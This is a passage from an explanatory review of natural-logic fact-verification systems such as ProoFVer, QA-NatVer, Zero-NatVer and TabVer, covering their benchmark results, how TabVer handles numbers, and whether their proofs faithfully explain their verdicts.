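| Zero-NatVer with Llama3-8B | 62.55% | 53.20% | 57.35% | 86.57% |
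| Llama3-8B, asked directly | 61.70% | 24.04% | 63.98% | 87.95% |
| ProoFVer, trained on all of FEVER | 55.22% | 37.72% | 48.04% | 81.68% |
| QA-NatVer, trained on 64 FEVER claims | 68.41% | – | – | – |

QA-NatVer has the best result in Danish, 5.86 points ahead of Zero-NatVer. Like FEVER's claims, the Danish ones are artificial and come from Wikipedia, which probably helps QA-NatVer. QA-NatVer has no results for the other languages because it had chunkers only for English and Danish.

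The direct prompt's 24.04% in Chinese is worse than random guessing, so the prompt probably failed there, and Zero-NatVer's large lead is weak evidence that proofs help. In Arabic, Zero-NatVer is not far above the 52% that a system would score by calling every claim false. The Russian and Ukrainian results look high partly because one verdict is much more common than the other. ProoFVer's macro-F1, a score that gives each verdict equal weight, is 51.77 there, compared with 79.89 for Zero-NatVer and 84.41 for the direct prompt.

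### How TabVer reads numbers

All of these systems compare pieces of text, but a table often doesn't contain the figure that a claim mentions. For example, a claim might give the number of towns in a district when the table only lists the towns. Natural-logic operators can't count rows, so TabVer does the calculation first and then assigns an operator that relates the claim span to the result.

This requires treating numbers as sets. Aly and Vlachos start from two readings of numbers that linguists distinguish. In most sentences a number is exact. "2 goals" and "5 goals" then exclude each other without covering all possibilities, so the operator is alternation. In sentences that reverse the direction of entailment, a number usually means "at least that many". For example, if everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus, so did everybody who scored 5, and the operator is forward entailment.

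Words such as "about" widen the set of numbers a claim covers, so evidence of 99 goals supports a claim of "about a hundred". Round numbers can have the same effect without such a word. Many readers would accept "a hundred goals" for a player who scored 101, but few would accept "101 goals" for one who scored 100. Less leeway is acceptable in a scientific article than on social media. TabVer's operator model learns from the annotated proofs how to interpret numbers, rather than applying a fixed margin of error.

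### How TabVer calculates and combines verdicts

TabVer first splits the claim into sub-claims that each state one fact. For each sub-claim, a language model writes questions about the important spans and answers them from the table. To answer a question, it extracts the relevant cells, applies a function and returns an arithmetic expression, which consists of the function's name and the result. The functions are count, sum, difference, average, minimum, maximum and comparison, plus a copy function for figures that need no calculation. The expression includes the function's name because a count of 5 and a difference of 5 mean different things.

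Constraints on the output prevent some errors. The model can extract only numbers that occur in the table, and it must begin the calculation with a word that stands for a permitted function, such as "Adding". If the question can't be answered from the table, the span gets the independence operator. The rest of the proof works as in QA-NatVer.

Take the claim that in 2018, Ortegal, a district in Spain, had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000. The table lists four municipalities with their populations. TabVer makes two sub-claims:

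| Sub-claim | Calculation | Expression | Operator for the number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortegal had three municipalities | Count the four municipalities | COUNT 4 | Alternation | Refuted |
| Ortegal had a population larger than 12,000 | 3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 | SUM 12,238 | Forward entailment | Supported |

The year and the name match in both proofs, so each gets equivalence. "Larger than 12,000" stands for the set of all numbers above 12,000, which includes 12,238, so the relation is forward entailment.

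Fixed rules combine the verdicts on the sub-claims. The claim is Supported if every sub-claim is Supported, and Refuted if at least one is Refuted. Otherwise the verdict is Not Enough Information. Here one sub-claim is Refuted, so the whole claim is too.

In a single proof, the alternation followed by forward entailment would have ended in Not Enough Information. Splitting the claim also helps when two separate facts are wrong. For example, checking the two denials separately would remove ProoFVer's error on the *Psych* claim.

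### TabVer's results

Aly and Vlachos trained TabVer on 64 claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset of more complex claims about Wikipedia text and tables. They tested it on the 2,011 development claims whose evidence consists only of tables, and supplied the correct tables, so the results don't include retrieval errors. They mainly compared TabVer with a classifier built on MistralOrca-7B, the language model that TabVer uses for its questions and answers, and with Binder, which uses the same model to translate claims into database queries.

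| System | All claims | Claims that need numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TabVer | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| MistralOrca-7B classifier | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| Binder, with claims split into sub-claims | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Always answering Refuted | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| QA-NatVer | 54.0% | 52.6% |

Aly and Vlachos report that TabVer beats Binder by 10.5 points, but they are comparing it with the version of Binder that doesn't split claims. TabVer's lead over the better version is 8.7 points. TabVer also had more training information than the classifier, because the researchers wrote sub-claims, calculations and proofs by hand for all 64 training claims. A classifier called TAPAS, trained on 18,836 claims, reached 73.0%, only 1.6 points more than TabVer.

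The arithmetic accounts for only part of the gain. In a single run, removing both the arithmetic expressions and the output constraints lowered accuracy on numerical claims from 71.4% to 61.0%. Removing only the constraints lowered it to 66.2%, so each accounts for about half of the loss. Aly and Vlachos also checked which functions TabVer chose for 160 claims. It chose correctly for 76.0% of them, about as often as Binder (76.5%), but most of its correct choices were for claims where it only had to copy a figure. Of the 28 claims that required counting, TabVer chose correctly for 46.4% and Binder for 85.7%. Only one claim required a sum like the one in the Ortegal example.

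On TabFact, a dataset with tidier tables and two equally common verdicts, TabVer scored 65.6% without further training and Binder 65.1%. Binder led by 4.3 points on simple claims, and TabVer by 3.0 on complex ones. Database queries suit regular tables but cope less well with small differences in wording. In one FEVEROUS example, the claim has "Asiacom Philippine" where the table has "Asiacom Philippines". Binder's query found no match, so it labelled the claim Refuted, whereas TabVer could mark the names as equivalent. Unlike a proof, which has to cover the whole claim, a query can also leave part of it out.

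To test how the systems read numbers, Aly and Vlachos took 91 supported claims and changed a number in each. The figures below show how often a correct verdict of Supported stayed the same. (The paper's text swaps the classifier's and Binder's results for adding 1; these follow its table.)

| Change to the claim | Should the verdict stay Supported? | Classifier | Binder | TabVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
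| Add 1 to the number | No | 63.4% | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Raise or lower it by 25% | No | 31.7% | 51.9% | 23.6% |
| Round it and add "about" or similar | Usually | 40.6% | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Add a false "at most" or "at least" | No | 32.9% | 53.8% | 31.8% |
| Add a true "at most" or "at least" | Yes | 37.8% | 78.8% | 49.1% |

The first row counts in TabVer's favour because FEVEROUS annotators had instructions to refute claims whose numbers didn't match exactly. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems that combine neural networks with logic, nevertheless lists exact numerical matching as a weakness of TabVer. Both assessments are fair, since TabVer detects small errors more often than the other two systems but still accepts more than a third of them. It also rejects about half of the claims that correctly use "at most" or "at least".

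### Later work and newer models

Aly's doctoral thesis, *Neuro-symbolic fact verification* (2024), combines three strands of this work in one system for text and tables: using proofs to decide when to stop retrieving evidence, training on few examples, and arithmetic. This seems to be the latest system in the series. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking that runs to the end of August 2026, lists the group's four systems and no successor. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) introduced a dataset of 304 real claims to check against statistics over time. Its baseline prompted language models directly for a verdict and a justification, without a natural-logic proof. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63.57%.

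Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), from another group, question whether the automaton is necessary. In *MorphNLI*, they turn one sentence into another by small edits, and a classifier labels each edit as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They tried the natural-logic automaton but got better results by taking the first label that isn't entailment. This rule can't handle double negation, since a second contradiction never changes the outcome. Their task was general inference between sentences, so the result may not carry over to fact verification.

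There appear to be no published tests of the four systems on models released after 2024. Better models would probably help, since Zero-NatVer's accuracy on SciFact rose from 41.67% with the smallest Llama 2 model to 60.33% with the largest. But direct prompting has improved too. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) reports results for Qwen3 models on TabFact's complex test claims, without any training on the task. The model with eight billion parameters scored 58.0% when it answered immediately and 77.6% when it reasoned step by step first, and the one with 32 billion scored 84.5% with reasoning. TabVer scored 62.1% on the complex claims in the development set. The difference in claims alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between TabVer and the models that reasoned. Strong and colleagues' direct prompt asked Llama3 only to choose a verdict,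 so their comparison may understate what a model can do without a proof.

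## Checking whether a proof explains the verdict

Asking a language model directly for a verdict can be as accurate as building a proof, or more so, which leaves explanation as the main reason to build one. Krishna and colleagues describe ProoFVer as "faithful by construction", and the later papers also call their proofs faithful. The argument goes like this:

1. The automaton reads the operators and nothing else, so they alone determine the verdict.
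2. The proof displays every operator, in the order in which the automaton reads them.
3. The proof therefore displays what determined the verdict.

The first two steps hold for ProoFVer, QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer, and for each sub-claim in TabVer. Anyone with the automaton's table can therefore recompute the verdict and work out how a different operator would change it, which highlighted words and written summaries don't allow.

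The conclusion is true of the automaton but not of the whole system, because a neural network chose the operators and the proof doesn't show why. Three questions therefore need separate answers, which the last column gives for ProoFVer's proof about the song that "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh.

| Question | Does the design guarantee an answer? | The DJ Fresh proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the verdict follow from the operators? | Yes | It does: the operators lead to Supported |
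| Is each operator correct? | No | One is wrong: forward entailment should be alternation |
| Why did the network choose each operator? | No | Unknown, but deleting "mistakenly" changed none of them |

### A generator that picks the verdict first

A generator could read the claim and the evidence, choose a verdict by some hidden process, perhaps from the claim's wording alone, and then write operators to fit. It could use equivalence throughout for Supported, and change one operator to alternation for Refuted or to independence for Not Enough Information. It could put the alternation on "short story" and "novel", where it is correct, or on two identical names, where it is clearly wrong. The verdict follows from the operators in both cases, so the argument above applies to this generator as well as to one that really compares the spans.

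Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, raised this objection against a different kind of system. They studied text classifiers in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor sees only those words. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. But the selector can make the decision itself and then pick words that will lead the predictor to the same answer. In their invented example, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector leans towards "negative" because of the word "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, so the explanation looks reasonable while hiding the real cause.

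They also tested whether the selected words could carry hidden information. A separate model tried to guess each classifier's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On one news dataset it was right up to 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using the positions, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

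Jacovi and Goldberg's objection also applies to natural logic, though they don't discuss it, with the network as the selector and the automaton as the predictor. Krishna and colleagues cite two of the systems that Jacovi and Goldberg's paper tested as precedents for the phrase "faithful by construction".

Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation method as faithful if it accurately describes causal information about how the system reached its decision. A proof meets this definition for the automaton's part of the work. They add that the system should also behave the way people will assume it does when they see the explanation. Someone reading a proof will assume that each operator came from comparing the two spans next to it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating built-in interpretability as an unproven claim until someone tests it.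 They also suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness, since almost no explanation of a neural network will be perfectly faithful.

Judging by the systems' designs, this objection seems to apply most to ProoFVer. It reads the whole claim and all five evidence sentences before it writes the first operator. The program that made its training proofs also filled in missing operators by checking which ones led to the known verdict. QA-NatVer's operator questions contain only the two spans, so the model has much less opportunity to choose an operator to fit a verdict.

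### How often the operators are correct

We can't tell from a system's accuracy whether its proofs explain its verdicts, because a wrong proof can end in the right verdict. Kekatos and colleagues point out that none of the standard fact-checking datasets include correct derivations, so a system that outputs a proof is scored the same way as one that outputs only a label.

Aly and colleagues had people check the proofs' operators by hand. They chose 20 claims, spread evenly over the three verdicts, for which ProoFVer and QA-NatVer gave the same verdict. The two systems' proofs contained 114 operators in total, and three annotators who did not write the paper judged each one. All three agreed on 84.8% of the operators. The annotators judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's operators correct, compared with 63.4% of ProoFVer's.

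The proofs averaged about three operators. If errors were independent, about 68% of QA-NatVer's three-operator proofs and 25% of ProoFVer's would be entirely correct. These figures are rough because errors probably cluster in difficult claims, but they suggest that most of ProoFVer's proofs contain a mistake.

Yet the fully trained ProoFVer gives more accurate verdicts than QA-NatVer, by almost ten points according to Aly and colleagues. This is partly because many errors in a proof don't change the automaton's verdict, such as negation in place of alternation at the first contradiction, or any wrong operator after the proof has reached Not Enough Information. Aly and colleagues suggest that ProoFVer may also have learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its training proofs, which a program had derived with rules specific to FEVER and which contained errors.

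To test this idea, they looked at pairs in which the claim span and the evidence span were identical, where the operator should be equivalence. QA-NatVer chose equivalence for all 17,774 of its identical pairs. ProoFVer had 9,832 such pairs and chose a different operator for about 16.3% of them:

| ProoFVer's operator for identical spans | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 8,233 | 83.7% |
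| Independence | 1,274 | 13% |
| Reverse entailment | 193 | 2% |
| Forward entailment | 84 | 1% |
| Alternation | 48 | 0.5% |

The program that made the training proofs assigned equivalence to identical spans, so ProoFVer can't have learned these errors by imitating that rule. Each of the 1,274 independence operators forces the verdict Not Enough Information. These operators would be expected if the model sometimes chose that verdict first and then assigned the operator with little regard for the span, but they don't prove that it does. Identical words can refer to different things, such as two films with the same title, and the model could also make mistakes without choosing a verdict first. A more direct test would be to change the evidence for one span and see whether the operators for unrelated spans change too.

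### Inputs that the proof leaves out

Two of the systems also use information that never appears in the proof. In QA-NatVer, this information is the verdict score sᵥ, which the system uses alongside the operator score to select a proof. The verdict score comes from a question about the whole claim, which the model answers much as an ordinary classifier would.

The whole-claim question can decide the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one way of splitting the claim gives a proof of Supported with an operator score of 0.8, and another gives a proof of Refuted with 0.7. On operators alone, the system would answer Supported. If the whole-claim question adds 0.3 to Supported and 0.6 to Refuted, the totals become 1.1 and 1.3, and the system answers Refuted. The reader sees the Refuted proof but not the whole-claim score that decided it. Removing that score lowered accuracy by 3.7 points,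 so it must change the verdict for at least 3.7% of claims.

Zero-NatVer's proofs leave out the comments that its language model writes while aligning the spans, although the signals in those comments limit the choice of operators. If every span gets a supporting comment, the verdict cannot be Refuted, whatever the operator questions would have produced. In the *Oliver Twist* proof, the reader sees the negation but not the comment explaining it. When Strong and colleagues removed the signals, average accuracy fell by 6.78 points, a larger effect than that of QA-NatVer's verdict score.

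The papers present the verdict score and the comments as ways to build better proofs, but how the systems work suggests that these inputs also weaken the claim that the proofs are faithful. The best reply is that the verdict still follows from the displayed proof, whatever else influenced the choice of operators. QA-NatVer has a further defence, because the verdict score can only change which way of splitting the claim the system selects, not the operator for any pair of spans. But if a faithful explanation has to reveal everything that substantially influenced the verdict, both systems' proofs are incomplete. Developers could easily fix part of this by showing the verdict score and the comments next to the proof, though the comments are also generated text and may not reflect the model's reasons either.

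### Tests with human readers

Krishna and colleagues tested whether ProoFVer's proofs help people predict its verdicts. Fifteen participants each guessed the verdicts for 12 claims shown with proofs and 12 shown with evidence alone. They were doctoral students, postdocs and industry researchers, mostly in computer science and computational linguistics, and none knew how natural logic determines a verdict. The test covered 60 claims and produced 180 guesses for each type of explanation.

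| ProoFVer's verdict | Correct guesses with the proof | Correct guesses with evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67% | 73.33% |
| Refuted | 86.67% | 70.00% |
| Not Enough Information | 66.67% | 65.00% |
| All | 81.67% | 69.44% |

For Not Enough Information, the difference is a single guess out of 60. Krishna and colleagues found that participants often filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge. Without knowing the automaton's rules, participants also could not tell that one unrelated pair of spans determines the verdict.

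The gains for the other two verdicts are substantial, but the comparison is biased in favour of the proofs. Participants who saw a proof saw only the evidence sentences it quoted, while the others had to read all five retrieved sentences. The proofs also used English phrases instead of operator symbols, and some of these phrases nearly state the verdict. Negation, for example, appeared as "Evidence span refutes claim span". The imagined generator that picks its verdict first would do just as well on this test, since its operators always match its verdict.

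In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

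Aly and colleagues ran a similar test on the 20 claims from their operator check. Six students of computer science or linguistics, again with no knowledge of natural logic, predicted the verdict from the proof alone. They were right for 90% of QA-NatVer's proofs and 76.9% of ProoFVer's. They also agreed more about QA-NatVer's proofs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 compared with 0.60 for ProoFVer's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

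The same students rated how plausible each proof seemed on a five-point scale. QA-NatVer averaged 4.61 and ProoFVer 4.16. ProoFVer's rating is high given that more than a third of the operators in its proofs were wrong. With six participants and 20 claims, the averages are imprecise, but they suggest that readers don't reliably notice incorrect operators.

### Overlap with human rationales

Krishna and colleagues also checked whether ProoFVer's proofs point to the words that people consider decisive. For 300 development claims, they took the words that FEVER's annotators had removed from the original Wikipedia sentence when writing the claim. For example, one claim said that Prague Castle "feeds" over 1.8 million visitors annually, where the original sentence had "attracts". To get the matching words from ProoFVer, they took the evidence spans in its proof, left out those marked as equivalent,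 and removed any words that also appeared in the claim, which left "attracting" in this example.

ProoFVer's overlap with the human choices scored 93.28 out of 100. The classifiers CorefBERT and KGAT scored 87.61 and 86.42, based on the words that received the most attention in each model. This method favoured the two classifiers, because Krishna and colleagues chose the attention cut-off that gave the best score for each claim.

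ProoFVer had a different advantage, because the program that made its training proofs used the same kind of annotation logs to choose the operator for the changed phrase. The model had in effect been trained to find such phrases. The result indicates that proofs usually point to the right part of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the network relied on that part. Jacovi and Goldberg say agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and they advise against using it to judge faithfulness.

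### Valid proofs of misleading claims

In a survey from outside the group, Kekatos and colleagues accept that ProoFVer is faithful by construction because its verdict is a deterministic function of the proof it displays. They also say it guarantees that the evidence entails the explanation, but that would require every operator to be correct, and many were incorrect in the operator check.

They also warn that a formal derivation can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Their main concern is with systems that translate claims into logical formulas. If the translation is wrong, the result is a "confidently wrong certificate", which they consider worse than having none because it looks trustworthy. Natural logic avoids the translation, but a wrong operator causes a similar problem because the automaton then applies its rules correctly to a relation that doesn't hold. Splitting a claim into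 sub-claims, as TabVer does, can also change its meaning, and Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when a split preserves the truth of the original.

A proof can even be correct at every step and still mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) apply this objection to approaches including ProoFVer and Zero-NatVer. Suppose the evidence establishes only that tariffs for France will go up by 10%, and the claim is that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will. The claim follows logically, and because "France" forward-entails the longer phrase in natural logic, the verdict is Supported. But most people would take the claim to mean that other countries might be affected, and nothing in the evidence suggests that.

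Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would inspect proofs consistently, or notice a misleading implication if they did, so showing users the proof and letting them judge may not be enough. They propose, but don't test, having a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim so that the system can check those too. Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on formal methods but think it is weaker for claims about arithmetic.

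### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

Neither of the tests above involved professional fact-checkers. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents about how they work and what they need from automated tools. The interviewees wanted explanations that they could replicate and that trace the system's reasoning, cite specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information.

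Natural-logic proofs meet some of these needs well. They quote the evidence, and a reader can repeat the final step by hand. They also show where information is missing, since reverse entailment and independence mark the parts of a claim that the evidence doesn't establish. But they show only part of the reasoning, and they include no measure of uncertainty. The last gap would be easy to narrow, because QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer already calculate scores for their operators but leave them out of the proof.

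Results from students and researchers may not carry over to professionals. Warren et al. cite a study in which written explanations helped members of the public identify false information but didn't help journalists. In another study they cite, explanations made people more likely to rely on a system when it was wrong. Aly et al. and Strong et al. both warn users not to confuse an explainable verdict with a correct one.

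A better test for fact-checking would measure whether people can tell when to reject a verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study of this kind. Participants see a claim, the evidence, and the system's verdict with its uncertainty and an explanation. They then decide whether to use the verdict and identify the information that led to their decision. The same design could test whether readers of a natural-logic proof notice a wrong operator before they accept the verdict that follows from it.
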